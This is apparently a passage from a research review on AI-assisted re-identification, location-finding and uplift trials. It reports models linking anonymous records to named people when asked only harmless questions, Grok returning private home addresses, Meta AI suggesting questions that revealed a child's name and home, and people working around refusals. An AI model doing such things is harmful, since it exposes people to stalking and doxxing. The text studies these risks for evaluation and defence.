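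The count also doesn't give the agent's precision, because Ko and colleagues don't report how many of the other 30 histories led to a wrong name and how many led to none. The ten names are corroborated but not confirmed, since AOL never released the true ones. Checking by hand has the same weakness here as it does for the redacted interviews, where the agent produced six more names.

If most of the ten identifications are right, the harm is that any search those people made about an illness, a debt or a family crisis can now be traced to them. The successful matches relied on evidence from outside the search history, such as business registrations, institutional pages and the titles of unusual projects. However, the test did not include a run without web access, so Gemini might have been able to name some of the people from memory.

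Only one of the study's open-web identifications has a confirmed answer. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users, and selected 30 conversations that revealed something personal. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the conversations together to the agent, which correctly named one member of the group. Most of the conversations pointed only to a broad set of people. Nobody recorded who wrote which session, so this result doesn't give an identification rate either.

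### Identification that nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues built a controlled benchmark, InferLink, to test when models make such links. It has 60 pairs of invented tables, each table with ten rows and nine columns of data. Exactly one person appears in both tables of a pair, identified in one and anonymous in the other. The two tables share five columns, so a model can find the person by comparing rows, without a web search.

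The benchmark varies the type of clue, whether the user asks a harmless question or openly asks for an identification, and whether the user already has a particular person in mind. The clues can be personal habits (such as how often a customer asks for refunds), places and times, or a mixture. One pair of tables, for example, contains a shop's purchase records and some anonymous product reviews. In the harmless version, the user asks whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second version, the user asks for any customer who appears in both tables, and in the third, for the reviews of one specified customer.

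Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases even when the question was harmless. GPT-5 did so in 8 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 24. Claude 4.5 made the identification in 16 of 20 cases with personal habits, 16 of 20 with mixed clues and 14 of 20 with places and times.

The design of the tasks makes this less surprising than it sounds. Ko and colleagues made every task depend on both tables and allowed no shared customer number to join them. An analyst who wants to know whether reviewers spend more has to work out which reviewer is which customer, or settle for comparing averages. The researchers also write that their scripted conversations elicit "an identity hypothesis", apparently in all three versions, which leaves some doubt about how neutral the harmless version was.

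Still, the models could have avoided the match. GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for usefulness on the harmless questions and identified someone in only 13% of them. The usefulness score is lenient because it measures whether the model completed the task, not how good the answer was. Because only one person appeared in both tables, no method could have shown whether reviewing and spending were related.

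Ko and colleagues then instructed the models not to link the two tables, to refuse requests to identify anyone, and to offer group statistics instead.

| Model and request | Person identified | With the instruction | Usefulness | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, harmless question | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, anyone in both tables | 85% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5, specified person | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
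| Claude 4.5, harmless question | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5, anyone in both tables | 92% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5, specified person | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The instruction prevented nearly all identifications. On the harmless questions, it lowered usefulness by 0.05 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5. These drops are modest, but they affect people who had asked for nothing improper. In a summary for general readers, Ko and colleagues write that the instruction also "made the AI refuse legitimate work". The largest drop was Claude's, from 0.99 to 0.45, in cases where the user had asked for a specified person's anonymous records. Some of that drop reflects Claude following the instruction, which told it to refuse such requests. GPT-5's results show that a model can decline to make the match and still complete most of the task.

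Without the instruction, the models seldom refused even open requests to identify someone. The main exception was GPT-5 when the user specified a person and the clues were places and times. It refused 5 of those 20 requests, and its successes fell from 18 to 13. Ko and colleagues suspect that combining a named target with locations makes a request look more like surveillance. Even when a model withholds the name, its answer may still reveal who the person is. When Wen and Li told models with web access not to identify anyone, 58% of the answers that named nobody still described the person in detail, including their job and employer.

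### From location points to a front door

Earlier research showed that a few points are enough to single out almost anyone's trace in phone-location data, but coordinates contain no names, so a searcher has to find those elsewhere. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether an agent could find the names of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. To avoid using anyone's real movements, they generated three weeks of artificial points around each person's real home and, for those who had one, real workplace. They added random errors and fictional leisure stops, using a commercial dataset as a guide.

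The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, estimated the two addresses and searched public sources for someone who matched both. It checked an official building register to see how many households shared the home address. It was supposed to stop if the evidence was too weak. The table compares its answers with the researchers' judgement of who could be identified.

| Researchers' judgement | Agent named a person | Agent named only a household | Agent named nobody | Total |
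|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person identifiable | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only household identifiable | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not identifiable | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agent gave 19 names, of which 18 were correct, so its precision was 94.7%. With so few names, the true figure could be from about 75% to 99%. Its recall was 42% of all 43 people, or 72% of the 25 whom the researchers considered identifiable. In two of the misses, it found the right household, and therefore the right surname, and in two others it found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence.

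The 72% depends on how Thees and colleagues decided who was identifiable. They searched the web by hand for each volunteer, with the true name and addresses available to them. Checking whether a known name appears with a known address is much easier than starting from the address, so the 25 probably include people whom an investigator without the answers would have missed, which makes the test demanding for the agent. A manual search can also overlook pages, so more than 25 volunteers may have been identifiable. Thees and colleagues don't state how long they searched, whether a second person checked their decisions or whether they made them before seeing the agent's answers.

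For a volunteer who wants to know their own risk, 42% is the better figure, since nobody knows in advance whether they belong to the identifiable group. It is also the right figure to compare with a 2007 study by Krumm, which found the names of about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces, because that 5% is a share of all the drivers. Thees and colleagues compared Krumm's result with their 72% instead.

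Only part of that increase is due to the agent. Krumm used real GPS data and a phone directory that had no entry for 43% of the drivers' addresses. Among the Swiss volunteers, a public residential register listed 19, other websites gave both the name and home address of 17, and company sites named 33. Thees and colleagues report that the agent identified people in the residential register more readily. A simple program that looked up each home address might have found many of the same people, but the researchers tested neither such a program nor a human investigator. They also ran each case only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

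Living in a shared building gave partial protection. Only 21 of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, so at least four of the 25 identifiable people shared a building with other households. A workplace or another public detail must have distinguished them from their neighbours.

Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name. All 43 runs finished in a day. Thees and colleagues argue that costs this low strengthen the case for treating such data as identifiable under European law. Real traces could be harder or easier to match to a name than the artificial ones. Their GPS errors can be larger, which makes it difficult to find the right building, but they also show the clubs, schools and restaurants someone visits, which could help confirm a name.

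### When a file does the work of a search

In the Netflix and InferLink tests, the models could link records without web access because the researchers had supplied files containing the candidates and the evidence, which a search would otherwise have to find. In terms of the five steps from inference to target, the model only had to compare them. If one of the files includes names, as a customer list does, a match gives the person's name, and switching off the browser would not prevent this.

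Holding two suitable files is not unusual. A shop has purchase records and reviews, and an employer has staff records and may have answers to an anonymous survey. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, write that designers of privacy protections often underestimate such outside data. They recommend that whoever holds anonymized data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals, rather than critics having to prove that somebody can.

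The boundary between the two kinds of test also depends on which files the user already has. The Swiss agent needed the web to link an address to a resident, but a user with a saved directory could have supplied it as a file. An assessor who tests a model with neither a browser nor a second file would miss this risk, so the test should include the sort of file a likely user would have.

An uploaded file helps only if it includes the right person, and the researchers made sure it did in both tests without web access. A searcher who starts with one stranger's search history usually doesn't know which staff page, business register or news report mentions that person, and so can't prepare the file in advance. In that situation, a bigger upload can't easily replace web search.

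## Commercial products and reported incidents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the people, the files and the tools, and they usually knew the right answers. Companies now offer similar combinations of models and tools to police forces and to anyone with a social media account. Most public information about these products comes from advertising, journalists' spot checks and users' complaints. These sources are weak evidence of how accurate the products are, but they show what people can already get without building anything themselves.

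### Raven and its reference collection

Police use Raven, a Graylark Technologies tool formerly called GeoSpy, to find out where a photograph was taken. In October 2026, Graylark added features for photographs taken inside homes, according to *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. An officer can submit one photograph of a room and learn almost immediately which listed property it shows. Cox writes that Raven clearly draws on sites that advertise homes for sale or for short stays.

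A language model could not do this from general knowledge. Sockets, radiators and window frames may suggest a country or a period of construction, but the United States alone has roughly 145 million homes, and identifying one of them takes about 27 bits of information. Visible clues that narrow the search to a city with a million homes supply seven of those bits. The other 20 have to come from a second photograph of the same room, stored with an address. Systems of this kind usually turn each reference image into an embedding, as Lermen and colleagues did to compare biographies, and return the closest matches to the new picture.

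A larger collection covers more homes but also contains more rooms that look alike. Suppose it holds pictures of 10 million homes, and each wrong home has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a photograph as well as the right one would. A search would then return about ten wrong homes on average. If other clues limit the search to a city with 100,000 of those homes, that average falls to 0.1. A model's rough guess at the location can therefore make a match far more trustworthy, even though the guess alone would not identify the house. If the right home is missing from the collection, any match is wrong, and the police may visit people who have nothing to do with the photograph.

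The public evidence that Raven can do this comes largely from its maker. Cox's article includes a screenshot from a Raven promotional video, for which the seller can choose the examples. Four days later, 404 Media's podcast page *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* (2026) described house-matching as something Raven "now says" it can do. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have both bought access to the tool, but 404 Media reported those purchases before it reported the interior features, so the purchases are not evidence that the features work.

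An independent test would need photographs that residents took themselves, because a picture copied from an advertisement would match the original. It would also need homes outside the collection, to measure how often Raven correctly abstains.

### Photographs and ordinary assistants

People without access to Raven can still show a photograph to a general-purpose assistant. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, warns that this could lead to covert surveillance, doxxing and discriminatory policing. Privacy International worked on the project with researchers from three universities, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded it.

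In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, university researchers Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) removed the hidden location data from photographs and used the same prompt to ask 25 models where each was taken. They do not mention giving the models search or map tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. It placed 61% of images within 1 km of their true location in a set resembling social media posts, and 23% and 19% in two sets of Flickr photographs. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

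The headline figure of 61% comes from a favourable set of photographs. About 85% of them contain text, which earlier experiments found to be among the most useful clues. The sample also looks small. The full set has 1,000 images, but all 25 models scored whole percentages, which would be very unlikely unless they were tested on only about 100 images. With 100 images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

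Some of the lower scores probably reflect missing answers more than poor guesses. OpenAI's o3 placed only 37% of the same images within 1 km, although averaged across the four sets it named the right city more often than any other model. It apparently gave no usable answer for about a third of the images. A large Llama model scored 14.8% on one of the Flickr sets and zero on the easier social media set, which looks like a fault in how the software read its answers.

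Grainge and colleagues argue that risk depends on the society in which people use a model as well as on what the model can do. This supports assessing the whole setting, but their tests, which date from August 2025 or earlier, cover only models on their own. Their results may understate what the same models could do as products with search, because search roughly doubled o3's accuracy in a small experiment by Luo and colleagues.

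Finding where a photograph was taken also has good uses. Privacy International mentions robotics and investigative journalism, and Grainge and colleagues add disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. Foeke Postma, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, has tested how well successive models locate photographs. He warns that their ability may level off or get worse, citing recent changes by OpenAI as a sign.

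Limiting answers to the nearest city would not neatly separate these uses from harmful ones. A city is enough for a geography lesson, and often for a reporter checking whether a video comes from the place in its caption. But a rescue team with a picture of a flooded street needs to know which street it is, and a detective may need to identify the room in a missing person's photo. Stalkers want the same level of detail, and selling a precise tool only to police would keep it from most of them, but much would then depend on how well each force supervises its officers' searches.

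### From a face or a name to an address

A picture can also reveal who someone is. In 2024, two Harvard students combined camera glasses, a face search engine and a language model to identify strangers they met. The face search engine did most of the identifying by finding other pictures of the same person online, and the language model extracted details such as a name from the pages containing those pictures. The students had to connect the services themselves, but by the end of 2025 at least one free chatbot could do the last step, finding a home address from a name, without any programming.

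Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, after Grok appeared to give a well-known businessman's home address to users of the social network X, the news site Futurism tested Grok's free web version with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré) reports the results.

| What Grok returned | Names |
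|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Correct but out-of-date home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details, but not for the person sought | "a dozen" |
| Refusal | 1 |

(The counts add up to 34, so either the dozen is approximate or one name appears twice.)

Grok's first answer gave a current home address for 30% of the 33 names. With so few names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The rate also depends on which names the journalists chose, because a rare name may belong to one person in the country while hundreds of people may share a common one. Dupré does not explain how they chose the names.

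The 30% may understate what a persistent user could get. When Grok found several people with similar names, it often listed them with their addresses and asked for more details to narrow the search. It also volunteered phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names and addresses. A former partner, who knows the victim's age and family, may be able to pick out the right address from such a list.

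In more than half of the cases, Grok gave either an old address, where somebody else may now live, or the details of other people. A stranger with only a name could therefore easily go to the wrong home. The lists of similar names at least made the uncertainty visible, whereas an out-of-date address can look exactly like a current one.

Futurism did not test Grok without search, but what Grok memorized in training is unlikely to explain these results. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, models without tools could hardly name a professor's students, and most people have a smaller public record than a doctoral student. Dupré attributes Grok's answers to databases that collect addresses from around the web, which Grok seemed to check against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, also thinks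 Grok took the addresses from data brokers. If so, the brokers had already linked the names to addresses, and Grok made the records easier to find and compare.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined similarly simple requests from Futurism, citing privacy. All three companies offered web search by then, so access to search alone does not explain the difference. The companies had also made different choices about which requests their assistants should refuse. xAI's terms of service prohibited using Grok to violate someone's privacy, but Grok refused only once in the test. xAI did not reply to Futurism's questions.

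EPIC later reported that the same three assistants and Meta AI refused, "at least immediately". Its test was weaker because EPIC asked only whether the assistant could provide someone's home address, without naming anyone. The same four assistants also declined in Futurism's second test of Grok, which concerned stalking. A few refusals of blunt requests don't show how an assistant would respond in a longer conversation or to a more innocent-sounding question.

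### The assistant that suggested the question

Meta AI's refusal in EPIC's test makes a complaint from September 2026 more striking. A mother in Utah had posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in a car. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she had not named the girl in the video and said she had never published her children's names on that account. On Facebook, Meta AI displayed a suggested question beneath the video about who the child was.

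The mother clicked on the suggested question, and Meta AI's answer named both of her daughters. It seemed to combine her own page with years of posts by relatives, including the children's grandparents. Meta AI then suggested more questions. One was about the daughters' ages, which it answered from birthday posts and birth announcements. Tech Times UK's *Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?* (2026) reports that another was about where the mother lived. By her account, the assistant combined old posts about former homes with newer information, although the video had no location attached. She also said that it showed a photograph she had deleted years earlier, and that she did not know how it had got there.

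Chen and colleagues call this aggregated information. The assistant could assemble it without the open web because Meta holds the posts. An assessor who tested the underlying model with web search switched off would have missed the problem. So would one who checked only whether the assistant refused a direct request for an address, because the product itself suggested what to ask.

According to Tech Times UK, a Meta spokesperson told Yahoo Tech that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts and that its answers use only information the user can already see. The company also acknowledged that the mother should not have received those suggestions and said it had fixed the issue. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that Meta admitted it had "missed the mark".

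If the first part is right, the incident may be less dangerous than it looks. The mother was using her own account, which presumably had access to family posts that a stranger's account would not. She said that the assistant had pieced together her information "to show people where I live", but her screenshots show only what it told her. Repeating the questions from an unconnected account would be a simple way to find out what a stranger would have seen.

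Even so, Meta's defence doesn't account for the effort that the assistant saves. A distant acquaintance may be allowed to see ten years of a family's posts but would seldom read them all to work out a child's name, age and neighbourhood. The effort required had given the family some privacy in practice. The reported fix concerns the suggested questions, and neither Tech Times UK nor Marketplace reports whether the assistant would still answer them if a user typed them.

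A month later, TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported on internal instructions for Muse, Meta's personal assistant. The instructions show that Muse builds profiles of its users and their contacts, including people who do not use it. An assistant that keeps such profiles up to date has already done much of the work of gathering scattered facts before anyone asks a question. The instructions are not evidence that anyone has used Muse to target a person.

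### From disclosure to harm

In the Grok test, journalists received the addresses, and in the Meta AI case, the mother saw the answers about her own family. Neither account describes someone using an assistant's answer to find a victim. Dupré's article on Grok includes an appeal to readers who know of stalking or harassment involving AI.

Whether these cases count as harm depends on the definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a public monitor that sorts press reports about AI into incidents and hazards. In *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), it classed the Grok case as an incident because it treats the release of private information as a harm in itself. That is reasonable, since a person whose address has spread cannot easily make it private again. But the classification does not imply that anybody was followed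 or attacked.

Incident reports cannot show how often people use these products to target someone. If Grok's 30% rate held for all users, 100 requests a month for a private person's address would produce about 30 correct ones, and 10,000 requests would produce about 3,000. Only xAI could count the requests, and it could not reliably tell from its logs whether a user was a stalker or someone sending wedding invitations. The number of news stories doesn't measure frequency either, because dozens of outlets can cover the same 33 searches, and a victim may never learn how a stalker found their home.

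They also cannot show whether an ordinary search would have been enough, because Futurism's journalists did not report looking for the same 33 people by hand. Dupré notes that the address databases are crowded and hard to read, which suggests that Grok saves time, but not how much. If a person with a normal search engine could find nine of the ten current addresses in five minutes each, Grok would add one address and save about 45 minutes. If that person could find only three, Grok would add seven addresses.

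If a court or police file contained an offender's conversations with the assistant and the rest of their search history, investigators could see whether the assistant supplied the address, whether the offender already had it and what they had tried before. Such files would cover only offenders whom the police identified and whose devices they examined. Someone who looked up an address, drove past the house and did nothing else would probably not appear in any of them.

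## Uplift trials and what they can attribute to tools

Uplift trials can show whether people do better with a model than with an ordinary search engine, a question the news reports about Grok left open. Researchers set two groups the same task, let both use the internet, and give one a language model as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, describes this as a common design. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the difference in success rates shows what the model adds to internet access. The trial can't measure what internet access adds to the model, because nobody in it has the model alone.

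### Four conditions and their interaction

Answering both questions takes four groups: people with neither the model nor the tools, people with only the model, people with only the tools, and people with both. Suppose that in an invented trial, participants try to identify the author of some posts and succeed at these rates:

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 2% | 10% |
| Model | 5% | 40% |

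The model alone raises success by 3 percentage points, so testing it without tools would make it look almost harmless. Adding tools to the model raises success by 35 points. Adding the model to tools raises it by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, and this is the only gain the usual two-group trial would report.

The interaction measures how much the effect of the model changes when people also have tools:

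interaction = (*p*ₘₜ − *p*ₜ) − (*p*ₘ − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate with neither the model nor the tools, *p*ₘ with only the model, *p*ₜ with only the tools and *p*ₘₜ with both. In the example, the formula gives (40 − 10) − (5 − 2), or 27 points. If the model and the tools each added the same amount regardless of the other, people with both would succeed 13% of the time (2 + 3 + 8). The remaining 27 points appear only when people have both, perhaps because the model suggests candidates that a search engine wouldn't, and the search engine can check them when the model can't.

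For this reason, there is no unique way to divide the total gain of 38 points. Adding the model first credits it with 3 points and the tools with 35, while adding the tools first credits them with 8 and the model with 30. Averaging the two orders gives the model 16.5 points and the tools 21.5, but this split is an accounting convention, not a trial measurement. A developer deciding what to restrict needs to know how much success would fall if either were removed. Removing the tools would lower it by 35 points and removing the model would lower it by 30. These losses add up to more than 38 because removing either one also removes the interaction.

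The size of the interaction also depends on whether we add or multiply the separate effects. The model alone multiplies success by 2.5, and the tools alone multiply it by 5. If those effects multiplied, people with both would succeed 25% of the time, which leaves 15 points to explain instead of 27. An interaction can also be negative. If the model could name 40% of the authors from memory, and tools raised this only to 42%, the interaction would be −6 points, because the model and the tools would mostly solve the same cases.

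In a group given both search and a chatbot, a person can search in one window and paste the results into the chatbot in another, or the model can run the searches itself. An agent may make dozens of lookups that a person wouldn't bother with, so measuring the effect of connecting the model to search would take a fifth group, with each setup tested separately.

### The biology trials

The best-known uplift trials concern biological weapons. Their results say little about finding people, but their designs would carry over.

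*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial by the research institute RAND in which 12 teams of three planned an attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two chatbots from 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The average was 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But with only four teams in the comparison group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. One of the chatbots also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the result partly reflects the refusals.

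OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. Half of the 50 biologists with doctorates and half of the 50 students had GPT-4 in addition to the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The results also don't show that experts benefit more, because only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

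OpenAI ran GPT-4 without browsing or other tools for security reasons, and acknowledged that such tools could make the model considerably more useful. Participants could use both GPT-4 and the web, but the model could not search the web itself, so the trial cannot show what giving it web access would have added. It also cannot show how much the participants' own searches contributed, because nobody had GPT-4 without the internet.

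The randomized trials with novices that followed were longer and used much stronger models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%).

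So few people succeeded that the result is only weak evidence against a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which a count of successes doesn't measure.

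This trial had only two groups, so it couldn't separate the effect of the models from that of the tools either. According to its records, people with models searched the internet less than people without them, so the difference between the groups combines any benefit from the models with any loss from searching less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) came closer to including a third condition. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with no laboratory work. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models as well. The abstract's figure of "4.16× more accurate" for people with models is an odds ratio; their accuracy was about three and a half times as high as with the internet alone. The trial was only partly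 randomized, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the models without any human user. On one set of questions about human pathogens, novices with the internet scored 10.4%, novices with the internet and models scored 41.3%, and models alone averaged 41.1%. Access to models raised the novices' scores by about 31 points, but only to 0.2 points above the average for models alone. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and models alone averaged 10.7%. Some of that gain may have come from a few participants finding questions from the test posted online.

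Even these figures do not isolate the effect of the tools. Testing a model alone, rather than with a person who has no internet access, removes the person and the internet together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Some participants also used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web, so for them the model already included a tool.

An ambiguous comparison group can make a trial still harder to interpret. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), tested AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confirmed a material gain only for radiological ones. The group without the model "is instead provided access to public tools", meaning an ordinary search engine. This wording leaves open whether people with the model could search too. If they could not,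 the study compared the model alone with tools alone. In the invented example above, that comparison would be 5% against 10%, and the model would seem to make people worse at the task even though it adds 30 points for people who also have the tools.

In the same study, one group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from having more time.

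### The nearest trial for locating anything

No published randomized trial appears to have measured how often people identify or locate a particular person with and without AI. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir, 2024) comes closest, but it tested locating places. It randomly assigned 60 people at a university to use either Microsoft's Bing search engine or Bing Chat, a version of Bing built on a language model. Participants had two minutes to mark each of six Google Street View scenes on a map, and earned up to 5,000 points per scene depending on how close they came.

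People using ordinary search averaged 3,189 points, compared with 2,725 for people using the chatbot. In two minutes, the search users made roughly two searches per scene, while the chatbot users asked roughly one question. The instructions ruled out searching with the image, so everyone had to describe the visual clues in words, which some chatbot users found difficult.

Wazzan and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference, but the result is less firm than it looks. The analysis they describe accounts for differences between scenes but not between participants, even though each participant made six guesses. They also excluded five participants who never used their assigned search tool, which can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The chatbot replaced ordinary search instead of adding to it, so its users could not switch to ordinary search when it failed.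 The trial therefore compared two kinds of search and could not separate the model's effect from that of the tools.

Results like this are one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term. The word implies that AI improves performance, which a trial may not find.

### What human baselines can replace

Existing human baselines can partly stand in for the group that has only tools. The three doctoral students who compiled profiles for Chen and colleagues could use the internet, and so could the 268 people who tried to work out where the DoxBench photographs were taken. But of the four conditions, the main DoxBench test compared tools alone with something close to the model alone, so the difference in results doesn't measure what a model adds to search or what search adds to a model.

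A human baseline also depends heavily on who is tested. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) used eight volunteers, including its own authors, who had little or no experience of GeoGuessr. *NAVIG* (2025) compared its system with GeoGuessr players who had time to consult maps and guidebooks. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), expert players averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to a miss of about 70 km, while the best AI agent averaged 4,352, equivalent to about 207 km. The experts' figure uses the better of two players' guesses in each round, so a single expert would probably have scored lower. A stalker is more likely to be an ordinary person than a GeoGuessr expert, and an ordinary person would certainly have scored lower.

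With a suitable baseline, researchers can estimate whether an agent could replace a human searcher, but not how much the searcher would gain from using it. A mediocre agent may supply the one clue the searcher missed, and a good agent may help little if the searcher ignores its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often scored lower than the models available to them.

Watching people work with AI can explain some of these differences. In *OSINT Clinic* (2024), participants used ChatGPT in investigations based on public sources. They found it useful for dividing up the work but complained that it knew little about smaller businesses. This was a design study, not a trial, so it doesn't show whether they would have found more or less without ChatGPT.

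### Designing a trial with consenting subjects

A trial of personal targeting would need people who agree to let strangers look for them. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues built profiles only of their own team members, so they had consent and could easily check every answer. But the four authors are computer science students or researchers at one university, and a group that small and similar cannot show how often a search would succeed on other people.

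Researchers could also recruit subjects from outside. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025) recruited 19 social media users through a university notice board, with ethics committee approval, and gave each a $65 voucher. All of them posted photographs at least weekly and had at least 100 followers, and the oldest was 37. A targeting trial with similar volunteers would mostly measure the risk to young, active posters. People hiding from an abusive former partner, who have the most to lose, would be the least likely to sign up.

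Lermen and colleagues did not need volunteers for their edited profiles. If researchers took the same approach in a trial with human searchers, dozens of strangers would look into the lives of people who had never agreed to it.

A subject's consent does not cover relatives at the same address, or someone with a similar name whom a participant picks by mistake. A trial could limit the harm by forbidding contact, having participants enter their answers into a closed system, and deleting wrong names once the system has scored them. Participants would also leave with practice in finding people, which is a separate concern. OpenAI vetted its participants before the biology study, and an advisory board for the trial by Hong and colleagues considered the risks of publishing the results.

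To compare the conditions fairly, each searcher could look for a different subject under each condition, with every subject appearing equally often in all conditions. The trial would need many subjects as well as many searchers, because some people are far easier to find than others. Even a thousand searches would give a poor estimate for people in general if they all targeted the same ten volunteers, however precise the result was for those ten.

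Measuring an interaction takes more people than measuring a simple difference because random error from all four groups adds up. If the true rates were those in the invented example and each group had 38 people, for a trial about as large as the one by Hong and colleagues, the estimated interaction of 27 points would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If the success rate with both were 23% instead of 40%, the interaction would be 10 points. Detecting it in 80% of such trials would take about 260 people per group, or more than 1,000 in total, if each person searched once.

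Such designs are not unusual. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a planned online experiment that varies two factors at once and has five conditions. Its participants will judge an ambiguous counter-terrorism case rather than search for anyone.

The main outcome would be whether the participant gave the right name or address, which the subject could confirm. Wrong names, abstentions and time taken would also matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing for a statistically significant effect. Description alone would be a poor way to estimate an interaction, but detailed records would be valuable in a targeting trial because they would show whether the right name first came from the model, a search result or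 the participant.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to let the model refuse requests. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the RAND teams had to work around refusals. A trial with refusals measures the product people can currently use, while a trial without them measures what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards, or with an open model that never had any.

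### Results that age

A careful trial can be out of date before it ends. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues were running theirs. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing several models together adds little to it. This schedule works only if developers can still tighten safeguards after release, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

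Trials may also understate what a model can do, because participants need time to learn how to use it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture to one. Outside a trial, someone looking for a single person may have months to practise.

Findings of no effect are especially likely to become outdated as models improve. A year after RAND's 2024 trial, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that newer models could already guide motivated users. They relied on examples rather than another trial, so their evidence does not measure how much the models' help had grown. Similarly, Bing Chat's poor result does not show how well a late-2026 agent that can examine the photograph itself would perform.

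The comparison group also becomes outdated. In 2023, giving people internet access without AI was simple, but search engines now include AI summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries, and four of the 76 people in their internet-only group still reported using AI occasionally. A trial that blocks the summaries measures what AI adds to a kind of search that fewer people now use. Leaving them on would match how people search, but would usually reduce the measured gain from a separate assistant, even if the assistant were just as useful.

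## How developers test models that can browse

Randomized trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly rely on their own quicker tests before a release. They publish the results in system cards, which describe what a model or product can do, how it might cause harm and what the developer has done to prevent that. OpenAI's cards for two products from 2025 are the best place to start, because web access was central to both.

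### Deep research and personal data

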